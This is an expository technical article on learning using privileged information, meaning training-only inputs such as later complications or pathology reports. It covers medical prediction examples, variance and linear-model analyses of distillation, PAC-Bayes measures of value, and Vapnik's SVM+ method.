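# Learning Using Privileged Information: Training-Only Inputs and Their Use in Medical Deep Learning

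## What counts as privileged information

Learning using privileged information trains a machine learning model with extra information about each training example that the model will not have in use. The idea comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a model needs before its predictions on new cases become reliable, and researchers have since applied it to deep neural networks. Many of the standard examples come from medicine, because hospitals have far more data on past patients than on a patient who has just arrived.

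*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) introduces the setting with a surgeon who wants to forecast, before an operation, how the patient will be doing three weeks after it. The forecast matters because 13% of surgical patients have complications and 1% die, according to *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*. The ordinary input, x, is everything on file before the operation, such as diagnosis, blood tests and scans. The label, y, is the outcome at three weeks. The privileged information, x*, is the hospital's record of what happened to past patients in between: the procedures, the complications during surgery, and the symptoms after one and two weeks. This record clearly bears on the outcome, but it is unavailable for a patient who is still waiting for the operation.

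Ordinary supervised learning works from pairs (x, y). Here the training data are triplets,

(x₁, x₁*, y₁), …, (xₙ, xₙ*, yₙ),

which come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution P(x, x*, y). The task is to pick, from a given set of functions, the function f with the smallest risk R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), the probability of a wrong answer on a new case. Neither f nor R contains x*. Vapnik and Izmailov stress that the goal is the same as without privileged information, and only the training data are richer. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, keep this definition: privileged information changes how the machine learns the predictor and leaves unchanged what the predictor may use afterwards. They add an assumption that most earlier work leaves unspoken, namely that x* is a property of the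 data and does not depend on the learner. The complications on file are the same whichever model the hospital trains. A number that the model itself generates along the way, such as its current error on an example, would not qualify.

### Training, inference and the measures of success

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels of past cases. Inference is the use of the finished model on a new case. A model can fit the past cases too closely and pick up accidents of the sample, for instance that the sickest patients of one year happened to share a blood group. Because of this problem, called overfitting, researchers measure success on test cases that were not used in training.

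A claim that privileged information helps needs a comparison with the same model trained on x and y alone, with equal tuning and training time. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUPRC summarizes what fraction of the model's alarms are correct as it finds more of the true cases, so its value depends on how common the outcome is.

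*Sepsis Trajectory Prediction Using Privileged Information and Continuous Physiological Signals* reports a model with the electrocardiogram as x and further signal features as x* during training. In a small cohort of critically ill patients, the model reached an AUROC of 0.68 ± 0.12, compared with 0.65 ± 0.13 for its baseline. The difference is much smaller than the spread, so it is at best weak evidence of a gain. In a larger and more varied cohort, the privileged features were less informative in every scenario.

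A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 go on to have the outcome. Halving every risk predicted by such a model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC, which depends only on ranking, unchanged. *Development and internal validation of time-to-event risk prediction models*, a study of complications within 30 days of bowel surgery, found that its models ranked patients well but did poorly on scores that penalise wrong probabilities. It gives rare outcomes and incomplete follow-up as the likely reason.

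### A teacher who explains

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find), proposed the idea in 2006 as "Learning Using Hidden Information", in an afterword to the second edition of his book *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*. Vashist and Vapnik (2009) developed it under its present name in *A new learning paradigm*. They started from the role of the teacher, who in classical machine learning only attaches the correct label to each example, whereas human teachers also explain, comment and compare. Vapnik and Izmailov write that people are widely believed to need far fewer examples than any learning machine, and that the teacher's explanations might be why. The hope was therefore that a machine with such a teacher could learn equally well from fewer examples.

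*SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) lists the three original examples from the 2009 paper, which are close to the surgical case. In the first, the task is to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year, where x is the patient's present symptoms and x* is the symptoms at three, six and nine months. The second is diagnosing cancer from a biopsy image, where x* is the pathologist's written report. Vapnik and Izmailov imagine a report that describes "aggressive proliferation of cells of type A among cells of type B", in terms quite unlike pixels. The third is predicting the direction of an exchange rate, where x* is later rates from historical data. The 2009 paper also tested poetic descriptions of handwritten fives and eights, written by an expert. The researchers turned the descriptions into 21 numerical features, such as stability, aggressiveness and tilt to the right. After training, the classifier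 had to distinguish the digits using only 10-by-10-pixel images.

An experiment on proteins illustrates the definition most clearly. The task is to classify proteins into families from their amino-acid sequences (x), and the privileged information is their three-dimensional structure (x*), which is slow and difficult to determine. Vapnik's *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* gives error rates for models that have the structure never, in training only, and in both training and use. For one pair of families the errors were 43.3%, 6.7% and 0%. For another they were 36.2%, 36.2% and 0%, so having the structure only in training didn't help, even though a model that also had it in use made no errors. Across 77 such pairs, training with the structure cut the error by a factor of 1.6 or more in 39 and made no difference in 11.

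Bokov and colleagues build their theory on the same comparison. They call the model that still uses x* at test time an oracle, because nobody can deploy it. They do not assume that a model given x* only during training always performs between the oracle and the baseline, though one would expect it to.

### Six arrangements that look similar

Several other common set-ups also involve data that are available only some of the time. They differ in what the model receives in training and in use.

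| Arrangement | In training | In use | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information | x, x* and y | x | Complications on file for past patients, for a forecast before surgery |
| Missing value | x with gaps, y | x with gaps | A kidney blood test that only some patients have had |
| Optional input | x, often a further input, y | x, sometimes the further input | An X-ray model that also accepts the referral note |
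| Extra prediction target | x, y and a second label | x | A model that predicts infection and also length of stay |
| Fusion | Several inputs and y | The same inputs | The preoperative record together with monitor data from the operation |
| Pretraining on paired data | Pairs of x and x*, then x and y | x | X-rays with their reports, then a pneumonia classifier |
| Label leakage | x with traces of y in it | x without the traces | An antibiotic order from after the diagnosis, as input to a forecast of that infection |

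A missing value is one that the model expects but does not have. *Increasing efficiency of SVMp+ for handling missing values in healthcare prediction* gives the usual causes: doctors order different tests for different patients, protocols change, and institutions cannot always see one another's data. Researchers usually discard patients with incomplete records, drop the incomplete variable, or fill the gap with a predicted value. A privileged input does not need to be filled in at prediction time, because the final model does not use it. A variable recorded for only some of the training patients can also serve as privileged information, so researchers do not have to discard either the variable or the patients.

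An optional input differs from privileged information because the deployed model can still receive it. The model must therefore work with or without that input, which can affect how reliable its probabilities are.

Fusion is the easiest approach to distinguish from learning with privileged information. The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning in Image-Based and Clinical Biomedicine* (Warner, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that simply joining two kinds of data into one input generally requires both at training and at test time. In *Improved predictive models for acute kidney injury with IDEA*, the AUROC for kidney injury after surgery was 0.84 from preoperative data and 0.87 when the model also had data from the operation. The second model runs after surgery, so its AUROC does not show how well a preoperative model could perform if it used the operative data only in training.

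Privileged information is harder to distinguish from extra prediction targets. Length of stay, for example, is known only for past patients, just like x*, and the final model again takes x alone. Such a variable is a target if the model must learn to predict it, and privileged information if part of the training procedure takes it as input. Comparing gains across papers therefore requires knowing which role each paper gives the variable.

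Pretraining on paired data is a similar borderline case. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to place each image close to its caption in a shared numerical space, and Warner and colleagues describe ConVIRT as its biomedical forerunner. Such training needs no label y and is not aimed at a particular diagnosis. Warner and colleagues do count the reports as privileged information when a chest X-ray model learns to match them and to diagnose at the same time. Some methods deliberately combine the two approaches. *Privileged Contrastive Pretraining for Multimodal Affect Modelling* (2025) applies this kind of pretraining to emotion recognition, with physiological signals as x* and plain video as x, and the finished model uses only the video.

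Label leakage occurs when a model takes as input the kind of data that should serve only as privileged information in training. Yang, Tourani and colleagues (2021), in *Strategies for building robust prediction models using data unavailable at prediction time*, wanted to predict hospital-acquired infections at the end of surgery. Postoperative data predict infection better than anything known by then, because they are recorded closer to the event. If the researchers had included those data in x, the model would have scored well on historical records, but in the recovery room those fields would have been empty. They kept the data out of the final model and tried 12 methods of using them in training. No baseline without postoperative data ever performed best, though the best of many methods has an advantage over a few baselines by chance alone. One can check for leakage by deleting x*, and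 everything computed from it, from the test records. A model that takes only x will give the same predictions as before.

### Hard cases

A tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan is privileged information if nobody will draw outlines for new patients. It is privileged in the same way as a pathologist's report, even though the radiologist drew it by looking at x. If software draws the outline from the scan at inference, the outline is an intermediate step of f and therefore ordinary. If the purpose of the model is to find the outline, the outline is the label.

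Whether a variable is privileged depends on when the model runs. A laboratory result that comes back a day after admission is privileged for a forecast at admission and an ordinary input for a forecast the following evening. *Predicting postoperative delirium assessed by the Nursing Screening Delirium Scale* divides the hospital stay into three phases (before anaesthesia, during it, and from its end to the first delirium check) and trains a separate model for each combination of phases. Measurements taken under anaesthesia are legitimate inputs to a model that runs in the recovery room, but a model that runs before anaesthesia could use them only as privileged information. A paper that calls a variable privileged therefore needs to state the moment of prediction. If the late result is also part of how doctors define the disease, as creatinine is for acute kidney injury, the privileged input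 x* is close to being the label y.

A photograph of a patient's other eye is an ordinary second input where the clinic photographs both eyes, as is common in screening for diabetic eye disease. It becomes privileged information if the developers have photographs of both eyes but the deployed device photographs only one. If each eye counts as a separate example, one may end up in the training set and the other in the test set, and the test then no longer measures performance on new patients.

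Privileged information, x*, is by definition never available at inference. If only some hospitals supply a patient's age and the model uses it when it is available, age is an optional input rather than privileged information. The developers could make age privileged by using it in training and building a final model that does not take it as an input, even at hospitals that could supply it.

### Where privileged inputs come from

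Vapnik sorts his own examples into advanced technical models, future events and holistic descriptions. Medical uses fit a slightly different division, into four sources.

The most familiar kind of privileged information is an expert's reading of the input x, such as an outline, a report or a list of findings. If the expert looked only at x, the reading adds the expert's knowledge of what in x deserves attention, but no new facts about the patient.

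Privileged information from a better instrument adds facts that the ordinary input lacks. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) describes a case where the training site has images from advanced scanning equipment, but the classifier must work from low-quality images in the field. The protein structures and the physiological signals in the emotion study also belong in this category.

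Some privileged information is measured after x, as in the surgical case, the symptoms at three, six and nine months, and the postoperative data of Yang and colleagues. These inputs reflect events that had not happened when x was recorded, so they may include information that could not have been predicted from x.

The remaining source is information about the label rather than the patient, such as who assigned it, how experienced that person was, and whether colleagues disagreed. This information is unavailable for a new case, which has not yet been labelled. Sharoni and Sabato mention labels from paid crowds, where such data can show which labels are reliable. In the simple model they analyse, a function of x* identifies the training examples that the learner should ignore.

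The sources also differ in why x* is absent at inference. Later events and labeller data cannot exist at that point. An expert's reading or a better scan could be available, but getting one takes time or money. Vapnik and Izmailov justify their biopsy example on the grounds of time, because decisions during surgery cannot wait for a pathologist. For expert readings and better scans, the alternative to using x* only in training may be to obtain it at the bedside.

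One document can mix several sources. A pathology report that draws on a special stain combines a pathologist's reading with information from a better instrument. A discharge letter combines a doctor's reading with later events. It may also state the outcome, in which case part of x* is a copy of y.

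## What training-only information can and cannot improve

Privileged information does not change the limit on how well a model can predict y from x. It can only help a model get closer to that limit with less data or despite noisy labels.

Write η(x) for P(y = 1 | x), the true probability of the outcome among patients with ordinary input x. This is the best possible predictor from x. If a model outputs f(x), its expected squared error has two parts:

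E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − η(x))²] + E[(f(x) − η(x))²].

The first part exists because patients with the same x can have different outcomes, and no choice of f affects it. The second part is the model's distance from η, which better training can shrink towards zero. A model that also received x* could aim higher, at q(x, x*) = P(y = 1 | x, x*). For a new patient, however, x* is unknown, and averaging q over the values that x* could take given x leads back to η:

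E[q(x, x*) | x] = η(x).

The same limit holds for AUROC as for squared error, since no function of x has a higher AUROC than η. *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (2022), which deals with measurements taken between the moment of prediction and the outcome, states that such information "can only benefit learning, and not inference".

Any benefit of x* therefore comes from reducing the second part of the error. That part also shrinks as developers collect more labelled cases, so an input that helps a great deal with 200 patients may not help at all with 20,000.

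The argument relies on the training labels recording the outcome of interest. Suppose coding errors flip 20% of them at random. With unlimited data, the baseline then converges to 0.2 + 0.6η(x), and a patient with a true risk of 30% gets a prediction of 38%. More data of the same kind will not correct this error, but an x* that shows which labels are wrong can. The limit for predicting the true outcome from x is still η(x).

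A model's architecture may also be too simple to represent η. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) considers the case where x* consists of summary statistics, such as averages, of data the model already receives. These statistics add no information, but they let the network represent functions it otherwise could not, which lowers its minimum achievable error. A student without the statistics can match such a teacher only if its own architecture can reproduce the teacher's predictions.

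### Does all information originate in x?

Vapnik and Izmailov make a stronger claim. In their setup, a teacher produces x* from x according to some unknown probability P(x*|x). They argue in a footnote that the best rule based on x* cannot beat the best rule based on x, since "all information originates in space X". This is reasonable for their biopsy example, because the pathologist's report adds no facts about the patient to those in the image, so q(x, x*) equals η(x). The report is useful because it is a simpler description: a rule that uses a few of the pathologist's terms takes fewer examples to learn than one that uses thousands of pixels. The student can then try to imitate the simpler rule.

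But the claim does not follow from the definition of privileged information, and the surgical example contradicts it, because complications during an operation do not originate in the preoperative record. The same problem arises whenever x* comes from a better instrument. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, while an echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan that shows the chambers and valves in motion. Two patients can have the same ECG even though one's heart pumps much less blood. For a disease of the heart muscle or valves, the best rule using the echocardiogram will usually outperform the best rule using the ECG, and no method of training an ECG model can close that gap.

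In *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) build this difference into their definition. (This is a different Yang from the author of the study on hospital-acquired infections.) They call x* privileged only if it improves predictions of y beyond what x allows, or I(y; x* | x) > 0 in the notation of information theory, so a biopsy report that adds nothing to the image is not privileged information. The two definitions lead to different expectations, because a student can in principle catch up with a teacher that reads the same image but can never gain all of an echo-trained teacher's advantage.

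### An electrocardiogram and an echocardiogram

Invented numbers make it possible to work out how much a very informative x* is worth. Consider a group of patients whose ECGs show the same abnormality, so that x is the same for all of them. Suppose that 30% would have a positive echo. The probability of disease is 0.95 after a positive echo and 0.02 after a negative one. The best answer from the ECG alone is

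0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.299.

A student can learn this number by averaging the labels of the group. The hard labels are ones and zeros, with variance 0.299 × 0.701 ≈ 0.210. A teacher that has learned the two probabilities replaces each label with 0.95 or 0.02. The average of these soft labels is still 0.299, and their variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.182. This is only 13% lower, so 100 soft labels estimate the average about as precisely as 115 hard ones. The echo nearly determines the diagnosis, but it hardly helps the student, which still cannot tell from the ECG which patients belong to the 30%.

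The law of total variance explains why the gain is so small. It splits the variance of the hard labels into two terms:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, x*) | x] + Var(q(x, x*) | x)

0.210 ≈ 0.028 + 0.182.

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the echo result is known, and the teacher's soft labels remove it. The second term is the variation caused by the echo result, which remains in the soft labels. Soft labels help a lot only if the first term is large compared with the second, and the second is small if the ECG largely determines the echo result. With the same teacher, for example, the second term would be small for another ECG pattern that accompanies a positive echo in 98% of patients.

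| ECG pattern | Positive echo | Best answer from the ECG | Variance of hard labels | Variance of soft labels | Hard labels that 100 soft labels replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.182 | about 115 |
| Second | 98% | 0.931 | 0.064 | 0.017 | about 377 |

x* helps the student most when it removes label noise and the student can predict x* from x. A more accurate echo would reduce the gain for the first group. If the probabilities were 1 and 0 instead of 0.95 and 0.02, the soft labels would be identical to the hard ones and the gain would be zero.

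Even the small gain depends on a teacher that already has the two probabilities. Suppose the teacher instead estimates them from the same 100 patients, and 28 of the 30 patients with a positive echo have the disease, as does 1 of the 70 with a negative echo. The soft labels are then 28/30 and 1/70. Their average over the 100 patients is 29/100, the same as the average of the hard labels, so the student gains nothing.

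### A linear model with independent inputs

The same thing happens in a model with many inputs, which Yang and colleagues analyse. In their model

y = x·w + x*·v + ε,

where x holds d ordinary features and x* holds k privileged ones. All features are independent standard normal variables, and ε is noise with variance σ². The best predictor from x is x·w. The privileged part x*·v cannot be predicted from x at all, so to a model without x* it is simply more noise, with variance ‖v‖², the sum of the squared privileged coefficients.

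The baseline is a linear regression of y on x with n labelled cases. Its expected squared error in estimating w is

d(σ² + ‖v‖²) / (n − d − 1).

Distillation takes two steps. The teacher regresses y on x and x* together, and the student then regresses the teacher's predictions on x. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, work out the case in which both steps use the same n cases. Their approximate error for the student is

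d‖v‖² / (n − d − 1) + dσ² / (n − d − k − 1).

With 20 ordinary and 5 privileged features, 100 cases, σ² = 1 and ‖v‖² = 4, the baseline's error is 100/79 ≈ 1.27 and the student's is 80/79 + 20/74 ≈ 1.28. These errors are added to the squared prediction error of 5 that even a model with the exact w would have on a new case. A model that also had x* and the exact v would have an error of 1. The baseline's total error is 6.27, so a perfect method of using x* in training could reduce this total by at most 1.27.

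In this model, distillation from the same cases gives the same error as training on the labels. The teacher's predictions differ from the labels only by its residuals, and least squares makes these residuals uncorrelated, within the sample, with every input the teacher used, including x. A regression on x therefore has the same coefficients whether it is fitted to the labels or to the predictions. Provodin and colleagues, who also question much of the experimental evidence for privileged information, conclude that distillation slightly increases the error, but the approximation behind this conclusion drops a term as large as the apparent increase. Their practical conclusion that distillation does not help here still holds. The equality need not hold for neural networks, which developers usually regularize and stop early, so distillation could make them slightly better or worse.

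Yang and colleagues assume that the developers also have m further cases with x and x* but no label. The teacher trains on the n labelled cases and then supplies predictions for all n + m. The student's error becomes approximately

d‖v‖² / (n + m − d − 1) + dσ² / (n − d − k − 1).

Now the variation due to x* averages out over n + m cases instead of n. With 900 unlabelled pairs, the error falls from 1.27 to 80/979 + 20/74 ≈ 0.35. The baseline would need about 305 labelled cases to match this. Labelling all 1,000 cases would reduce the baseline's error to 0.10.

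Provodin and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to the unlabelled data rather than to x*, but here the gain needs both. Without x*, the teacher would predict x·ŵ, where ŵ is the baseline's own estimate, and the student would recover ŵ exactly. Training the model to predict x* as an extra target would not help either, because x contains no information about x*. Distillation helps because a teacher that receives both x and x* can attribute part of each label to x* and keep that part from distorting its estimate of w. If the teacher received only x*, its predictions would be pure noise relative to x, the student's only input.

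Adding privileged features can make the student worse. Each one gives the teacher another coefficient to estimate, which reduces the denominator n − d − k − 1, and a feature with a small coefficient may not help enough to offset this. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues used ten hidden features with coefficients from 10 down to 1, and the student did best when the teacher had fewer than all ten. They found a similar pattern in Amazon's shopping logs, where the task was to rank products by likelihood of purchase. A teacher given add-to-cart data had 2.29 times the baseline's ranking score, and a teacher given clicks had 2.12 times. But the first teacher's student scored slightly lower than the second's, at 1.073 times the baseline compared with 1.082. Both students kept little of their teachers' advantage over the baseline.

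### Extra cases or extra assumptions

Unlabelled pairs would also improve the ECG student. Suppose 100 patients have an ECG, an echo and a confirmed diagnosis, and 900 more have only the ECG and the echo. The teacher estimates the two disease probabilities from the 100, and the student averages soft labels over all 1,000. The variance of the student's estimate falls from 0.210/100 to about 0.028/100 + 0.182/1,000, and its typical error falls from 4.6 percentage points to 2.1. An accurate echo is an advantage here because it can substitute for the missing diagnoses. Many hospitals have plenty of scans but few confirmed outcomes.

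Statisticians have reached the same result for the related problem of estimating a treatment's average effect. Their counterpart of x* is a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, such as the amount of virus in the blood in an AIDS trial. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares the best achievable precision under several patterns of recorded data. Surrogates improve precision if they are recorded for everyone and some outcomes are missing, but not if they are recorded only for patients whose outcome is known. For a single group of patients, the paper's formula for the reduction in variance simplifies to (1 − r)/r times the variance of the soft labels, divided by the total number of patients, where r is the share whose outcome is known. With r = 0.1, it gives the improvement in the ECG example.

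These results concern population averages, so they don't automatically apply to predictive models, which have to estimate a whole function. They do show how general the obstacle is. Kallus and Mao assume nothing about the form of the relationship between surrogate and outcome, and *Surrogate-powered Causal Inference with Censored Outcomes* (2026) also concludes that an unrestricted extra variable "supplies no gain in the fully observed experiment".

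The word "unrestricted" matters because an assumption about how x, x* and y are related can substitute for extra cases. In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) study patients whose condition develops in steps between prediction and outcome. They assume a Gaussian-linear dynamical system, in which each state is a linear function of the previous one plus Gaussian noise. The present state then affects the outcome only through the states in between, so a learner can estimate each short step separately and combine the estimates. Under this assumption, they prove that learning with the intermediate measurements is more efficient than learning without them. Their method was also generally better than ordinary learning on three real datasets, which probably do not satisfy the assumption exactly, particularly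 when data were scarce.

Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, examine the assumption that a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. When this assumption holds, using it makes the estimate more precise, even if every outcome is known. The improvement is larger when the surrogate leaves more of the outcome's variation unexplained, as with the first term in the law of total variance, and it grew with that unexplained variation in their simulated studies of 1,000 people. When the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, the estimate is biased. Kallus and Mao describe a notorious case in which US regulators approved three heart drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and later trials found that the drugs increased deaths.

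### Potential and realization

The examples so far use formulas for particular models, but Bokov and colleagues look for a measure of the value of x* that does not depend on the learning algorithm. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which gives error guarantees for learners that output a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. A prior distribution over models is chosen before the data are seen. The theory then gives an upper bound on the error of any learner's distribution. The bound depends on the distribution's average training error and how far it is from the prior.

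The Gibbs posterior is the distribution that minimizes this bound. It multiplies the prior weight of each model h by exp(−λr(h)), where r(h) is the model's training error and the constant λ sets how strongly that error counts. The minimum bound depends on the data only through the partition function Z, the average of exp(−λr(h)) over the prior. Z is large if many of the models that seemed plausible beforehand also fit the data.

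Bokov and colleagues compare two such learners. The never-informed learner is the baseline, and the always-informed learner is the oracle, which keeps x* in use. The difference between their true errors is the potential of x*. To assess the potential from training data alone, they compute the log-partition gap,

ΔZ = log Z* − log Z,

where Z* is the partition function of the always-informed learner. The gap is positive exactly when the always-informed learner has the lower bound, that is, when its better fit outweighs the cost of searching a richer set of models.

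Realization is the part of this potential that remains when x* is no longer available. A fixed rule, the deployment map, turns each model of x and x* into a model of x alone. It might average over the values x* could take given x, or keep the part of a network that never used x*. The theory allows even a map that turns every model into the same constant, which discards everything the learner gained from x*. To account for such losses, Bokov and colleagues define D as the increase in average training error when the deployment map is applied to the always-informed learner's models. If ΔZ is larger than λD, the deployed learner's bound is certain to be lower than the baseline's.

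In the first ECG group, the potential is large, but none of it remains at deployment. With plenty of data, the always-informed learner's squared error approaches 0.028 and the baseline's approaches 0.210, so the potential is 0.182 and ΔZ is positive. For deployment, the map averages 0.95 and 0.02 into 0.299, which raises the error back to 0.210. D is therefore also 0.182, which cancels the whole potential. One of the protein pairs in Vapnik's experiments shows the same pattern.

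Another reason a positive gap guarantees nothing is that ΔZ compares upper bounds, and the learner with the lower upper bound can still have the higher error. To show that the always-informed learner is better, Bokov and colleagues need its upper bound to fall below a lower bound on the baseline's error, which is a much stricter condition. The deployed learner has to meet a similar condition.

They tested the gap on two small artificial problems. In the first, the learner had to estimate the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and x* was the cluster each point came from. The gap had a 0.911 correlation with the improvement on test data across different degrees of overlap, with 14 random datasets for each. In the second, 50 points lay inside or outside a circle, the labels near its edge were unreliable, and x* was a noisy measurement of the distance to the edge. As this measurement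 became noisier, the gap and the gain in accuracy shrank to zero together.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each experiment varied a single property of the problem, which affected both quantities, so neither shows that the gap could rank different kinds of privileged input, such as a report and a second scan. The deployed model kept all the parameters learned with x*, which avoids the harder step of transferring what a teacher network learned to a separate student. The guarantees apply only to error measures with a fixed maximum. Both experiments used a measure without one, so in these experiments the gap was a diagnostic with no formal guarantee. For a large neural network, Z is an average over every possible setting of the weights, which is difficult even to approximate.

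## Example difficulty and the support vector machine that uses it

The calculations so far use x* as a source of better training targets. Vapnik's original method, SVM+, uses x* only to estimate how difficult each training example is. Vapnik and Izmailov call this similarity control and distinguish it from their later proposal to transfer a rule learned on x* into one that works on x. SVM+ extends the support vector machine, which already has a measure of difficulty.

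### Margin and slack

A support vector machine (SVM) computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. With two blood tests per patient, the points where f(x) = 0 form a straight line on a chart. If one line separates the sick from the healthy, many others usually do too, and the SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip around it. It does this by minimizing ½‖w‖² subject to

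yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest strip.

In most medical data the classes overlap, and no line satisfies all of these constraints. The SVM then gives each example a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which it falls short of the required margin of 1:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

The constant C sets the weight of slack relative to the width of the strip. A sick patient (y = +1) with f(x) = 1.7 has a slack of 0. One with f(x) = 0.4 is on the correct side but inside the strip, and has a slack of 0.6. One with f(x) = −0.5 has a slack of 1.5 and is misclassified, as is any example with a slack above 1.

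### Why overlapping classes take more examples

Guarantees about a learned rule depend on how flexible the set of possible rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, h, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3, because lines can separate three points in a triangle in every way but cannot do this for any four points.

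If some rule in the set classifies all n training examples correctly, its true error is very likely to be at most of order h/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If every rule makes mistakes, the bound is the training error plus a term of order √(h/n), which shrinks far more slowly as n grows. Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that a bound that takes 320 examples in the first case takes 100,000 in the second, since 320 is roughly the square root of 100,000.

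A rule with a true error of 1% has only about a 1% chance of classifying 460 patients in a row correctly, so a rule that does so probably has a lower error. When even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner has to compare the rules' observed error rates, which are noisy. Measuring an error rate near 20% to within one percentage point takes about 6,400 patients.

### From an oracle to a teacher

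Vapnik and Izmailov offer a different explanation based on counting unknowns. If the classes are separable, the SVM uses n examples to estimate the N weights in w. If the classes overlap, it also has to estimate n slacks, so it always has more unknowns than examples. They call this a guess, and the argument is loose because w and b determine each slack, which equals max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)).

An oracle that knows the best rule in the set could supply that rule's slack ξᵢ⁰ for every training example. The learner would then minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰. These constraints can all hold at once, and Vashist and Vapnik proved in 2009 that the learned rule's error exceeds the best rule's by a term of order h/n, which is the fast rate, even though the classes still overlap.

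When the oracle gives a positive slack ξᵢ⁰, that slack and the label determine the best rule's exact output, f⁰(xᵢ) = yᵢ(1 − ξᵢ⁰). If the rule has N weights and one offset, N + 1 such examples would normally be enough to solve for the whole rule.

Since a real teacher doesn't know the slacks, the teacher in Vapnik's scheme supplies x* and a set of correcting functions that estimate the slacks from x*. The learner fits the decision rule and the correcting function jointly. If the correcting function has m parameters, the learner estimates N + m unknowns instead of N + n, and m need not grow with the number of examples.

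### The SVM+ objective

SVM+ uses a linear correcting function, ξᵢ = w*·x*ᵢ + b*. Training solves

minimize ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·x*ᵢ + b*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*ᵢ + b*) and w*·x*ᵢ + b* ≥ 0.

The first term keeps the strip wide, as before. The middle term keeps the correcting function simple, and a very large γ forces it to give every example nearly the same slack. The last term is the total slack, now computed from x*. The constraints require each example to stay within its estimated slack, which cannot be negative. Developers can discard w* after training.

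Suppose ten biopsy images come with identically worded reports, so SVM+ must give them all the same slack. A candidate rule needs no slack for nine of them and a slack of 2 for the tenth. This adds 2C to the objective of an ordinary SVM but 20C to that of SVM+, because all ten images must have a slack of 2. If the rule needed a slack of 2 for all ten, both machines would add 20C. SVM+ therefore penalizes an error more heavily than an ordinary SVM does when nothing in x* distinguishes that example from easy ones.

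The same mechanism appears in the form of the problem that SVM software usually solves. This form uses a kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ), a score for how similar two examples are, and the rule becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

Each training example votes for its own class, in proportion to its similarity to the new case and its influence αᵢ. In an ordinary SVM no αᵢ can exceed C. SVM+ adds a second kernel, K*, for similarity between privileged inputs, and maximizes

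Σ αᵢ − ½ ΣΣ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/2γ) ΣΣ (αᵢ + βᵢ − C)(αⱼ + βⱼ − C)K*(x*ᵢ, x*ⱼ).

The βᵢ are auxiliary variables. All αᵢ and βᵢ must be at least 0, and the sums Σ αᵢyᵢ and Σ (αᵢ + βᵢ − C) must both equal 0. One example can have an influence above C if others have less. The last term penalizes such a shift lightly between examples with similar x* and heavily between dissimilar ones. It adds no penalty for shifts among the ten biopsies, so a single image can have the influence that an ordinary SVM would spread over all ten. Two images with very different pixels can count as similar during training because their reports agree. After training, the model compares a new image with the training images using only K.

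SVM+ can also ignore x*. As γ approaches zero, the last term penalizes any departure of αᵢ + βᵢ from C so heavily that the ordinary limit αᵢ ≤ C returns. Gavrilov describes this as rejecting the privileged information when its similarity measure is unsuitable. This requires K* to distinguish between all the training examples, because examples with identical x* share a slack at any γ. Developers also have to find out from validation data that γ should be small. SVM+ has four settings to tune where an ordinary SVM has two, which is a disadvantage when labelled cases are scarce.

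Vapnik and Izmailov's later version, SVMΔ+, adds another way to reduce the teacher's influence. It lets an example's slack exceed the estimated value, but penalizes the excess at (1 + Δ)C per unit instead of C. With Δ = 0 the method is an ordinary SVM, and with infinite Δ it is SVM+.

### What the guarantee needs

The 2009 guarantee for learning with correcting functions has the form

error of f ≤ P(estimated slack > 1) + a term of order (h + h*)/n,

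where h* is the VC dimension of the set of correcting functions. The second term shrinks at the fast rate, provided that the correcting functions are simple enough for h* to be small. The first term is how often the correcting function predicts a misclassification, and the learner has to estimate that function from the same n examples. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that this estimate normally converges at the slow rate, √(h*/n). In that case the whole guarantee is slow too. They argue that a well-chosen x* can make it converge faster, and that finding such an x* is what distinguishes good teachers from poor ones.

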